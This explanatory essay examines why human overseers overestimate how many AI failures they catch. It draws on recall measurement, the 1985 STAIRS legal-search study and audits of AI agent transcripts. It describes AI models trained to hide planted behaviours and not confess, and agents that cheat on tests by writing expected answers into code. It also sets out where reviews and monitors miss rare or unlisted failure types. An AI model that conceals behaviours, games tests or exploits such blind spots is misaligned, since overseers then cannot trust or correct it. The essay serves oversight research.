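# Why human overseers overestimate how much of an AI system's failures they catch

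## What it means to catch a failure, and why missed ones stay out of sight

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does for errors and unwanted behavior, and deciding how to respond. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers do this both before and after a model's release. Each review produces a list of failures, meaning instances of the behavior the reviewers set out to find. The list includes only the failures they caught, but people tend to use it to judge how many they missed. The classic demonstration is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which studied lawyers working on a lawsuit who believed they had found over 75 percent of the relevant documents but had found about 20 percent.

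It is harder to establish whether people who check AI systems misjudge themselves in the same way, partly because a phrase like "we caught most of the failures" can mean several things.

### The reviewers and their material

Alignment auditors look for hidden or unintended behaviors in a model, which may conceal them. To study auditing methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 of these behaviors (secret geopolitical loyalties, for instance, or opposition to AI regulation), and trained them not to confess. An auditor can chat with one of these models, write the first words of its answer and let it continue, or inspect its internal activity. The auditor may itself be a language model using the same tools.

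Red teams try to provoke failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* distinguishes unstructured red teaming, in which testers get a broad instruction and rely on their own creativity, from structured red teaming, in which they get assigned categories of attack and a scoring guide. It also explains that fifty people with an hour each will try many kinds of attack, while five experts with the same total time, ten hours each, can develop long, multi-step attacks of one kind.

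Other reviewers read transcripts, which record the instruction an AI agent received for a task, its running commentary, and the tools it called. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) that its tests generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that reading every transcript by hand was not feasible when it looked for agents that cheat on tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models instead give each transcript a confidence score from 1 to 10, with an average of 5 or more counting as a detection. People then check the detections and use them to refine the scoring guide.

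A failure can get past all these people in two ways. It may be in a transcript that nobody flags, or it may never appear because nobody sent the prompt that would have triggered it, or nobody sent it often enough. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a tester who sends it once will usually see nothing wrong, while a tester who sends it 392 times has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of seeing the harmful answer at least once, by Stanford AIMS Lab's arithmetic. Transcript reviewers have a finite set that somebody could in principle read in full. A red team faces an endless set of possible prompts, so "the share of failures found" has no meaning there until someone specifies which prompts count and how often each occurs.

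### Four cells, two of them dark

The pile of transcripts is therefore the easier case, and it is already hard enough. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts of an agent at work. Reviewers flag 200 of them as possible failures. On a second, closer look they confirm 160 and reject 40. Every transcript now belongs in one of four cells:

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) | 200 |
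| **Not flagged** | unknown (false negatives, FN) | unknown (true negatives, TN) | 99,800 |
| **Total** | unknown | unknown | 100,000 |

Researchers who study document search have long used these cells to describe how well a search went. The formulas below for precision, recall and elusion follow *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021), a paper on legal and scientific document review. Prevalence is calculated from the same four counts.

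| Measure | What it is | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are failures | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Recall | Share of all failures that reviewers flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / (160 + FN) |
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are failures | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | (160 + FN) / 100,000 |
| Elusion | Share of unflagged items that are failures | FN / (FN + TN) | FN / 99,800 |

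Precision is 80 percent, and anyone who reads the 200 flagged transcripts can confirm it. The other three measures depend on FN, the number of failures among the 99,800 transcripts that nobody flagged. Recall is 80 percent if that number is 40 and 20 percent if it is 640. The reviewers can't tell these cases apart from the flagged transcripts, because in both they have the same 200 flags, 160 confirmed failures and 80 percent precision.

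Elusion, the share of unflagged items that are failures, can hide a large difference in how many failures were missed. It is 0.04 percent with 40 missed failures and 0.64 percent with 640, and both sound like excellent results. Grossman and Cormack (2020) give an extreme example in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If 1 percent of the documents in a collection are relevant and a reviewer marks every document irrelevant, elusion is 1 percent and accuracy (the share of documents with the right label) is 99 percent, even though the reviewer has found none of the relevant documents. To interpret elusion, someone has to multiply it by the number of unflagged items, which turns 0.64 percent back into about 640 failures, and compare the result with the number of failures found.

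People tend to rely on precision because it is the figure they can see. Blair and Maron gave this as part of the reason their result surprised people, since users of the search system had seen only the documents it retrieved, and most of those were relevant. Grossman and Cormack likewise conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. Either figure can be high while the other is low. In an American antitrust case about airline travel, one defendant handed over documents with a recall of 97 percent and a precision of 17 percent, so about five in six were irrelevant.

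Checks on AI reviewing tools also often cover only what the tools flag. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used an AI tool to search agent transcripts for shortcuts, broken instructions and other faults, then examined by hand a sample of the logs it had flagged. They correctly describe this as a check of the tool's precision. A sample of flagged logs can reveal false alarms, but no matter how large it is, it cannot show how many faults the tool missed.

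Reading a few unflagged transcripts, the obvious remedy, works less well when failures are rare. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behavior such as cheating. If the whole pile in the running example holds 200 failures, a prevalence of 0.2 percent, someone who reads 100 transcripts at random will encounter no failures about 82 percent of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰) and may well be reassured.

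### What "confirmed" leaves open

The table is also accurate only if the second look was right. Some of the 40 rejected transcripts may contain real failures, which would be misses too. When an AI tool selects transcripts and people then judge them, the review catches a failure only if the tool selects it and the people recognize it. The recall of the whole review is therefore the tool's recall multiplied by the people's. Grossman and Cormack give an example from legal searches: if a keyword search finds 70 percent of the relevant documents and reviewers recognize 70 percent of those, overall recall is 49 percent. A company that reports only its scanner's recall will overstate how much its review found.

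People also disagree about what counts as relevant. According to the studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, when two equally competent teams judge the same documents, the second team marks as relevant at most about 70 percent of the documents that the first team did. Any recall figure measures agreement with a reference set of judgments, which the field calls a gold standard. The figure is of little use unless the people who made the gold standard worked independently of the review they are grading.

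That condition is hard to meet with AI transcripts. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested AI scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks, such as an answer left where the agent can read it. They compared the scanners' results with human judgments on 742 transcripts, but the graders could see the scanners' output while judging. A flaw that both a scanner and a grader missed would be counted as no flaw, making the scanner's measured recall too high. There was a good reason to show graders the output, though, because some of the flaws the scanners found were difficult or impossible for them to identify without help. Blind grading would have produced a more independent but less complete standard.

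### Confidence in a flag and confidence in a review

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. A reviewer is well calibrated if, among all the claims that he or she makes with confidence *p*, a share *p* turns out to be true:

P(claim is true | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

If people judge their own certainty accurately, claims they make with 80 percent confidence should come true 80 percent of the time. Psychologists have mostly found that people are too sure. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reviews experiments in which participants answered questions, such as the length of the Nile, with a range they were 90 percent certain contained the right figure. Fewer than half of the ranges contained it.

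Someone reviewing AI transcripts can be well or poorly calibrated about whether each flag is correct, and also about recall, the share of all failures the review caught. Suppose the reviewers in the running example had attached a confidence of 80 percent to each of their 200 flags. With 160 confirmed, they would be perfectly calibrated on those flags. But that would not help establish whether they "found at least three quarters of the failures", which depends on the other 99,800 transcripts. Establishing calibration about recall takes many reviews, each with a stated estimate of recall and a later measurement. A single review can show only whether its estimate was too high or too low.

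### Instances, types and serious cases

Recall as defined so far counts instances, but a developer usually cares at least as much about failure types, meaning classes of failures that share a cause or pattern. Kapoor and colleagues evaluated an agent that came with a customer-service test called TAU-bench, and noticed only afterward that the agent's instructions included some of the test's own examples. This leak invalidated all of the agent's results, so the researchers didn't need to find each affected run. Low recall of instances can be harmless when reviewers have seen every type at least once, because the developer can repair the cause.

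The reverse is more worrying. Let the reviewers in the running example have missed only 40 failures, so that they found 160 of 200. Suppose that 150 of the 160 are the same trick, an agent writing the expected answer into its code to pass a test, and that the other ten belong to two further types. Suppose also that the missed 40 belong to five types that nobody has seen, and that four of them are the only serious failures in the pile. Then:

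| What the reviewers might mean by "most" | Found | Existing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| Types | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Serious instances | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The numbers above are invented, but real detection rates also vary between behaviors. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI auditor with ordinary chat access identified a planted behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When the auditor could also read summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, the first figure fell to 37 and the second rose to 41. An average over behaviors would hide which behavior the auditor misses most and how that changes with its tools.

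Reviewers also usually decide in advance which types of failure to look for. Mohl and colleagues chose four. A reviewer can score well on a list like that while knowing nothing about a fifth type, because failures of that type are left out of both the number found and the total. CAISI allows for unlisted types by adding a general "other" category to its list of known ways to cheat, but reviewers can use it only if they recognize the unfamiliar behavior as cheating.

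Severity should be measured on its own scale. Mohl and colleagues graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) through 1 (inconclusive signs) and 2 (a clear flaw that does not appear to affect the test's validity) to 3 (a clear flaw that changes who passes and who fails). Many tests of AI agents record much less detail. Kapoor and colleagues note that tests of web-browsing agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. There is reason to expect serious failures to be among the hard ones to find. Grossman and Cormack observe that in a typical legal search, perhaps 70 percent or more of the relevant documents are similar and matter little, while a minority look different and matter a great deal. They consider a review that systematically misses that minority deficient, however high its recall.

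### What it takes to show an overestimate

Moore and Healy separate three things that people call overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who thinks five quiz answers were right when three were. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others, and overprecision is being too certain of one's beliefs, such as an estimate of the Nile's length. Overseers who think they catch more failures than they do are overestimating. Showing this requires both the recall that reviewers believed they had and an independent measurement of their recall, and both numbers must refer to the same thing. If a team says it found most types of failure and someone then shows that it found a fifth of the instances, this doesn't show that it overestimated.

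It is easy to assume, without evidence, what share of failures overseers believe they catch. A company that releases a model after a review has judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it may believe that the review caught half of the failures. Overseers' beliefs could also be too low, because people tend to underestimate their performance on easy tasks. The measured share is uncertain too, because it depends on what counts as a failure. If two competent teams agree on only about 70 percent of cases, a reviewer who claims to catch 80 percent of failures but is measured at 70 may simply define "failure" differently. The gap between the lawyers' belief and their result, at more than fifty points, is too wide for that explanation.

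Blair and Maron could compare estimated with measured recall because their lawyers stated in writing, request by request, when they were satisfied that they had passed 75 percent. Research on AI oversight more often reports only the measured success rate. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an automated checker of scientific tests, whose recall on one set of tests rose from 83.3 to 91.7 percent when it could read full transcripts. AuditBench likewise scores an auditor by whether any of its ten final guesses matches the planted behavior. To test for overestimation, an experimenter would also have to ask the auditor, before revealing the answer, how likely it was that one of the ten guesses was right.

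## The 1985 study of lawyers who thought they had found 75 percent

A large company wanted to know how well its lawyers could find documents with STAIRS (Storage and Information Retrieval System), a search program that IBM sold. Blair and Maron's study was mainly about that question rather than the lawyers' confidence. STAIRS stored the text of documents and returned those containing the words a user typed. The user could also require several words to appear in the same document, paragraph or sentence.

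*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) describes the lawsuit behind the study. The City of San Francisco was suing the contractors who built BART, the Bay Area's rapid transit system, over cost overruns and missed deadlines. The defendant company faced a claim of $237 million and expected further suits.

### Searching until a lawyer signed off

The collection had just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 printed pages. Two lawyers and two paralegals had spent a year choosing them from a larger set, so the study's participants had already seen what they were searching for.

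The lawyers, the principal defense attorneys in the case, wrote 51 requests for information. A paralegal turned each request into search queries, ran them, and sent photocopies of the results to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, then either asked for more searching or stated in writing that the result was satisfactory. The lawyers could ask for as many searches as they wanted. According to Blair, no search ended after a single query, and many queries went through ten or more revisions.

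The lawyers also set the standard, saying they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents for each request, and 100 percent of the vital ones, to feel confident defending the suit. Blair and Maron took a lawyer's written statement to mean that, in that lawyer's judgment, the search had passed 75 percent. They started measuring only after they had that statement.

The conditions for the search were good. The searchers knew the case and the documents, and IBM thought highly enough of them to bring potential customers to watch them work.

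### Counting the documents that nobody had found

To calculate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed, in a collection too large to read. Random samples from the whole collection contained none. Blair later estimated that a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the collection.

So they looked close to where the lawyers had looked. Suppose a lawyer accepted the results of a query for documents that contain all three of the words "accident", "train" and "brakes". A document with "accident" and "train" but without "brakes" escapes that query, yet it is likelier than most to concern the same event. The researchers could define a neighboring set of documents by negating one of the search terms, and further sets by negating two. With *n* terms, each either required or excluded, there are 2ⁿ combinations. One of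 them is the original query, and another is the set of documents containing none of the words. That leaves

2ⁿ − 2

neighboring sets, six for a query with three terms and fourteen for a query with four. None of the sets share a document with each other or with the original results, so the researchers never had to read anything twice. They also widened the sets by adding synonyms, such as "incident" beside "accident".

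Many of these sets were still too large to read, so Blair and Maron drew random samples from them. The lawyer who had made the request graded the samples without knowing that they were not ordinary search results. Blair and Maron then used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the share in the set it came from.

Here is how the calculation works, with invented numbers. A search has found 30 relevant documents. The neighboring sets hold 400 documents between them, and 30 of a random sample of 100 turn out to be relevant, which suggests about 120 relevant documents in the sets. Estimated recall is then

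30 / (30 + 120) = 20 percent.

This figure is a maximum because the 120 covers only the neighboring sets. Any relevant document elsewhere in the collection would lower recall. Blair and Maron wrote that they might not have found even half of the missed documents. If the true number of missed documents in the example were 240 instead of 120, recall would be 30 / 270, or 11 percent. Blair later wrote that most of the missed documents were in the neighboring sets, but nobody searched the rest of the collection thoroughly enough to know. Sampling adds some error in both directions.

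The same lawyer judged both the documents the search had found and those it had missed, so disagreement between judges can't explain the gap between 75 percent and the measured figure. The researchers sent some sets to the lawyers again weeks or months later, and the grades were almost perfectly consistent. The lawyers sometimes changed a document's grade from "vital" to a lower one, but they never changed a document from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

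### One search in forty reached the standard

Blair and Maron set aside 11 of the 51 requests to check their sampling and look for bias in the grading, and scored the other 40. Mean recall was 20.0 percent and mean precision 79.0 percent. Recall ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent, and precision from 19.6 to 100 percent.

The results for single requests are more striking than the averages. The lawyers had declared themselves satisfied with all 40 searches, and only the one with a recall of 78.7 percent met their standard. The next best reached 50 percent. Since all the figures are maxima, even the one success is uncertain. These five requests show how little the lawyers could have learned from the documents in front of them:

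| Request | Precision | Recall (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.0% | 78.7% |
| 43 | 100.0% | 18.9% |
| 23 | 100.0% | 2.8% |
| 28 | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 33.3% | 4.2% |

For nine of the 40 requests, every document the search returned was relevant, but recall for those nine was never above 18.9 percent. The lawyer who read the results for request 28 saw about four irrelevant documents for each relevant one, yet that search had higher recall than any of the nine.

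The searches missed important documents as well as marginal ones. Blair (1986) published the breakdown by grade in *Full Text Retrieval*, which the original article had left out. Recall was 25.3 percent for vital and satisfactory documents together and 48.2 percent for vital documents alone, although the lawyers had said they needed all of the vital documents. The 48.2 percent figure may be too high because it excludes 13 requests for which the researchers found no vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that everybody missed, average recall for vital documents falls to 32.6 percent.

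The researchers also tested whether recall was low because paralegals ran the searches for the lawyers. They picked five finished requests at random and asked the lawyer to search for the same information without the paralegal and decide when to stop. The lawyer's mean recall was 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegal. The lawyer did better on three requests and worse on two, and the difference was not statistically significant. Five requests are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the lawyer, but even the lawyer's best result, 26.4 percent, was far below 75 percent.

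### How a search can miss four documents in five

Blair and Maron blamed the low recall on full-text search's assumption that users can predict which words the documents they want will contain. For one request, about an accident that was part of the lawsuit, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. The researchers later found documents that called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. Critics of what had happened tended to write "accident", while people who had been involved, and might be at fault, preferred something like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting about the accident opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other relevant documents described conditions before the accident and so could not mention it.

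Another search used the phrase "trap correction". The researchers found that some documents called the same thing the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". The system's inventor had called it the "Roman circle method" in his writing, and people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Tracing these names took more than 40 hours at the terminal. The researchers stopped because they ran out of time, and they had no sign that they had found every name. For a different request, the searchers had thought of three useful terms and the researchers found 26 more.

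The company had paid an engineer to spend 18 months building a thesaurus for STAIRS, at a cost of about $150,000. Blair reports that it did not lead to a single relevant document that ordinary searches had not already found. The thesaurus linked engineering terms with one another, but the lawyers needed the various ways people had talked about the legal issues.

Searchers could not simply use broader queries, because some single words returned more than 10,000 documents. They had to require several words at once, and each added word costs recall. For a relevant document to turn up, the searcher must think of every word in the query and the document must contain every one. If all these events are independent, the chance of retrieving a relevant document with two terms is

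P(S₁) × P(D₁) × P(S₂) × P(D₂)

where S₁ means that the searcher uses the first term and D₁ that a relevant document contains it. Blair and Maron's example has values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.126. Either term alone would have done much better, at 0.42 and 0.30. With five terms there are ten such probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.7, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent, and if each is 0.5 it is about one in a thousand. Queries with four or five terms were not uncommon in the study.

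The calculation is probably too pessimistic for any given query, because words about the same subject tend to occur together. It also describes one query, while the searchers combined the results of many. Another cause may have been specific to this collection. Blair explained in a 1986 article that the computer generally held only selected portions of each document, about 100,000 of the 350,000 pages in all, so a word in the omitted pages could not produce a match.

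### What the lawyers believed

The lawyers may have been satisfied because they judged completeness by the quality of what they saw, mistaking precision for recall. Blair and Maron tested this by checking whether the searches that lawyers accepted straight away had unusually high precision. Those searches had a mean precision of 85.4 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for all requests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

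The 1986 article has further evidence that the lawyers did not simply confuse recall with precision. In several cases, a lawyer asked for more searching even though more than 75 percent of the first set, and sometimes all of it, was relevant. In others, precision fell sharply as the search went on, but the lawyer was still satisfied in the end. Blair concluded that the misjudgment was "more complex than just a confusion of Recall and Precision".

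The lawyers do not seem to have mistaken precision for recall. Precision could still have had a milder influence on them, because the test compared the quickly accepted searches with an average that included them, which makes any difference look smaller. Searches that needed substantial revision ended with a mean precision of only 62.1 percent, but widening a search brings in irrelevant documents, so this doesn't show that low precision made the lawyers continue.

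The lawyers could also check the results against their own memory. Blair recalls that they sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than the search had found. They would carry on, and they always finished believing they had found at least 75 percent. In Blair's view, they remembered the gist of the documents, but not the wording or how many there were. Because they found some relevant documents easily, they then thought they had found nearly all of them. The information scientist Don Swanson had called this error the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960.

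The lawyers named 75 percent as the minimum recall they needed and later certified, request by request, that they were satisfied. They did not estimate their recall at 75 percent, though people often retell the study that way. A lawyer who signed might have believed that the search had found 76 percent of the relevant documents, or 95 percent, and the researchers did not ask how sure the lawyers were. If a signature meant what the researchers took it to mean, the lawyers overestimated recall by at least 55 percentage points on average.

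*FOMO* (2021), an article on legal document search, suggests that the lawyers' satisfaction may be a sign that 20 percent recall was enough for their purposes. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that the searches found all the relevant information, though not all the relevant documents. Documents in a lawsuit repeat each other, so a small share of them can contain most of the facts.

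Blair and Maron did not measure information separately from documents, so their data can't refute this. But two of their findings make it hard to accept as an account of what the lawyers believed. The searches missed at least about half of the documents that the lawyers themselves graded as vital. Blair and Maron also report that the lawyers were "equally astonished" when they learned the results, which they would have had little reason to be if they had knowingly settled for a fifth of the documents.

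The lawsuit had just been settled when the study took place, and the lawyers were grading hundreds of documents a day alongside their work on other cases. They may have accepted the search results sooner than they would have with a trial ahead. That would help explain the low recall, but they would still have been wrong about how much they had found.

### Salton's objections

The study's best-known critic was Gerard Salton, a computer scientist who had spent years developing automatic text search. *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (Salton, 1986) accepted the measurements but disputed the conclusions. Blair and Maron had argued that full-text search works badly on large collections and that documents indexed by people would be a better basis for thorough searches. Salton pointed out that they had not compared STAIRS with a manually indexed system or a smaller collection, so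 their data could not support either claim.

Salton also thought that STAIRS had done rather well. Searchers can usually trade precision for recall by making their queries broader or narrower, and 20 percent recall with about 75 percent precision is a normal result at the narrow end. The comparison was with Medlars, a medical search service whose documents professional indexers had labeled by hand. An evaluation of Medlars in the late 1960s used about 300 queries on more than 700,000 documents:

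| Medlars searches | Recall | Precision | Documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 19% | 80% | 40–50 |
| Average | 58% | 50% | 175 |
| Broad | 89% | 20% | 500–600 |

The results of the narrow searches closely resemble those from STAIRS. The broad searches returned a few hundred documents, which was laborious for users but far less irrelevant material than Blair and Maron had warned about. Salton also cited a 1970s test on 44,000 aerospace documents, in which computer searches of titles and abstracts reached 78 percent recall and searches of manually assigned index terms reached 56 percent.

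Blair and Maron (1990), in *Full-text information retrieval*, answered Salton point by point, in a reply that had already circulated among researchers for several years. Blair made part of their case against such comparisons in a 1986 article, where he questioned the older recall figures. Earlier evaluators had often asked searchers to name in advance the documents a search should find, or asked experts which ones it had missed. Swanson had argued that these methods overlook many relevant documents, and estimated that one classic British evaluation might have missed about 90 percent of them. If the Medlars evaluators also overlooked many, their recall figure of 58 percent was too high and the comparison with STAIRS is unfair.

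Salton was right that the 1985 study offered no evidence on manual indexing. But the dispute hardly affects the finding that the lawyers overestimated their recall. Salton agreed that they considered high recall essential and that they got about 20 percent. If the Medlars curve also applies to STAIRS, the lawyers could have got much higher recall by accepting more irrelevant documents. They had no reason to do so because they thought their recall was already high.

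### The evaluator who stops too soon

The disagreement over Medlars points to a general problem with recall figures, which depend on how hard evaluators look for missed items. In the invented example above, a search found 30 relevant documents and the evaluators estimated that it had missed 120, for a recall of 20 percent. Evaluators who stopped after finding ten missed documents would report 30 / 40, or 75 percent, and those who found none would report 100 percent. Blair wrote that "a sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations", because such an evaluator always reports good results.

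Blair gives three reasons why evaluators stop early. They may assume that searching is easy and take a few failed searches as proof that little is left to find. They may see their task as confirming that a system works, when they should be trying to show that it doesn't. Or they may not know where to look. Financial interests can also encourage high estimates. IBM said its internal studies had found recall of 80 to 90 percent for STAIRS. The company that commissioned the evaluation also had reason to hope for a high figure, because its apparent command of the documents had helped persuade the other side to settle.

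Even a persistent evaluator can report an untrustworthy recall figure. Counting too many documents as relevant makes the reported recall too low, so it mattered that the lawyers did the grading and did it blind.

Carol Tenopir's test on *Harvard Business Review* articles, published in 1985, shows how much the evaluator's effort can matter. She compared four ways of searching and counted as relevant only documents that at least one of the four had found. By that count full-text search did well, with an average of 3.5 relevant documents per search. Blair objected that nobody had looked for documents that all four methods missed. If a typical search had 50 relevant documents, a hypothetical figure Blair used, full-text search would have found 7 percent of them.

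The same caution applies when an AI developer reports that its reviewers caught 90 percent of known failures. Blair proposed stating the evaluator's effort along with the result, so that readers could compare evaluations made with similar effort. A "Level One" estimate would cover only the neighboring sets that come from negating one search term, Level Two would add those that come from negating two, and so on.

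*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) notes that researchers have not widely used Blair and Maron's method to build test collections. Cost is one likely reason, since the original study took two researchers and six support staff six months and almost half a million dollars.

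## Later measurements of search completeness in law and libraries

Blair and Maron studied only one search program and one lawsuit, but later studies found recall about as low among professional library searchers. Later studies also found that people who read every document can miss many relevant ones. There is less evidence about how much searchers thought they had found. In one experiment, most participants estimated their recall at more than 40 percentage points above the measured average. When legal search teams calculated their own recall, some of their figures were far too high and others far too low.

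### Nine searches for the same question

For *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. III. Searchers, Searches, and Overlap* (1988), Saracevic and Kantor took 40 questions from users and had experienced searchers run nine searches for each on DIALOG, an online database service. Outside professionals ran five of the nine with only the written question. Project staff ran the other four, two of which drew on a recording of the user describing the problem.

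Across all 360 searches, recall averaged 22 percent and precision 57 percent. The outside professionals averaged 20 percent recall, the same as the searches in the 1985 study. The searches also overlapped little. With nine searches per question, 22 percent recall means that the average relevant item turned up in only about two of them (9 × 0.22 ≈ 2). If all nine searches missed some relevant items, true recall was even lower.

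A typical search took 27 minutes, including preparation. Searches that took longer, used more terms or went through more rounds of revision were not significantly more likely to have above-average recall. But these searchers were not defending a lawsuit and had no 75 percent target, so they may not have considered 20 percent recall a failure. The figures show that low recall was common, but not whether the searchers expected better.

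### Reviewers who read every document

Nobody sees the documents that a keyword search misses, but having people read every document may not find all the relevant ones either. In 2007 the Sedona Conference, an American legal research group, warned that it is a "myth" that human review of large collections is as complete as possible, perhaps even perfect. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested this belief with data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event run by NIST, the US standards agency, where research teams try out search methods on the same documents.

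TREC's Legal Track imitates a lawsuit. In the 2009 track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, eleven teams searched emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that answered requests in an invented complaint. For each request, a senior lawyer known as the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant, and each team could consult that lawyer for up to ten hours. To score the teams, law students or professional reviewers graded a sample of the documents. Teams could appeal any grade to the Topic Authority, whose decision was final.

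Grossman and Cormack treated the reviewers' first grades as a manual review. They scored those grades against the final ones and estimated how the reviewers would have done on all 836,165 documents. They compared this estimate with the results of two teams that used technology-assisted review, in which people judge a small share of the documents and software helps them sort the rest. These teams examined 0.5 to 4.1 percent of the collection.

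| Request | Manual reviewers | Manual recall | Technology-assisted recall | Manual precision | Technology-assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| 202 | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| 203 | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| 204 | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
| 207 | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
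| Average | | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The manual reviewers missed between 20 and 75 percent of the relevant documents, even though they had each one in front of them. Technology-assisted review had much higher recall on requests 203 and 204, but on average only the difference in precision was statistically significant. Manual precision could fall as low as 5 percent because relevant documents were so rare. On request 201, the published figures imply that the reviewers marked only about 4 percent of the irrelevant documents as relevant, but the collection was so large that this produced about 36,000 false alarms.

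The comparison has some weaknesses as a test of which method is better. Grossman and Cormack picked the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review. Cormack had taken part in one team's work, and Grossman was the Topic Authority for request 204. Their results show that technology-assisted review can outperform people reading everything, but not that it usually does.

The manual recall figures are more useful here, but they may well be too high. The reviewers' sample contained a larger share of relevant documents than the full collection, and people may miss more when relevant documents are rarer. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a document and no team appealed, the final grades counted that rejection as correct. The analysis covers only recall and precision, so it can't show whether these reviewers overestimated their own performance.

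### Mistakes or differences of opinion

A reviewer who rejects a document that the Topic Authority accepts may be mistaken, or may have a different but reasonable idea of what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had rejected on two requests. They judged 65 percent of the rejections to be plain mistakes. For example, one request asked for anything about destroying documents, and a reviewer rejected an email whose author planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Grossman and Cormack attributed another 31 percent to misreadings of the Topic Authority's definition of relevance, and judged that informed reviewers could reasonably differ on only 4 percent.

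These percentages probably understate honest disagreement. Grossman and Cormack classified the 211 documents themselves, knowing that the Topic Authority had ruled all of them relevant. They also left out documents on which the Topic Authority had sided with the reviewers, and those may have included more of the close calls.

e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track*, a post on a lawyer's blog, describes the dispute that followed. Other researchers found that the probability of disagreement depended strongly on where a search system ranked a document, and suggested that relevance itself is fuzzy. The blog's author blames both human error and fuzzy relevance. In a comment on the post, someone from a firm that had supplied reviewers to TREC in later years objected that the reviewers could not use the firm's usual quality checks and never learned which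 of their decisions were wrong. The commenter also mentioned that these reviewers had an internal accuracy rating of 98 percent or higher. When relevant documents are rare, a reviewer can have a rating like that and still miss most of them.

Whatever the cause, experts disagree a great deal. Researchers often measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did:

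overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one reviewer picks documents W, X, Y and Z and another picks V, W and X, they share two of five documents, an overlap of 40 percent. Grossman and Cormack report that three professional assessors in an earlier TREC experiment had overlaps of 42 to 49 percent, among the highest on record. If two reviewers pick equally many documents and overlap by 49 percent, each has found about 66 percent of what the other found. Ellen Voorhees, who compared the assessors, therefore suggested 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision as a practical upper limit for search systems. All five technology-assisted results in the table exceed that limit, perhaps partly because the teams could ask the Topic Authority what counted as relevant.

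The choice of gold standard can change measured recall more than the choice of reviewer. Grossman and Cormack show this with data from a document review for the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two teams independently graded the same 5,000 documents, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Measured against the resulting grades, the teams' recall was 77 and 84 percent. Measured against the documents the company had originally handed to the government, it was 49 and 53 percent. A team that believed it had found 65 percent would have underestimated its recall by the first standard and overestimated it by the second. The first standard is lenient because any document that both teams rejected counts as irrelevant.

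Sampling adds further uncertainty. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, describes an evaluation in which graders read about 2,700 documents per request from a collection of 685,592. Most of the collection consisted of documents that no team had ranked highly. Graders read about one in 1,090 of those, so each relevant document they found there counted as roughly 1,090 in the estimated total. For one request, that total was 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 479 to 4,608. A search that found exactly 400 of them would have a recall of 16 percent by the central estimate, but anywhere from 9 to 84 percent across the interval.

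### How much searchers thought they had found

The closest parallel to the lawyers' misjudgment is a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly, which Grossman and Cormack cite in a footnote. Unlike the lawyers, the participants estimated what percentage of the relevant documents they had found. Most estimated about 51 to 60 percent, but average recall was only 7 percent.

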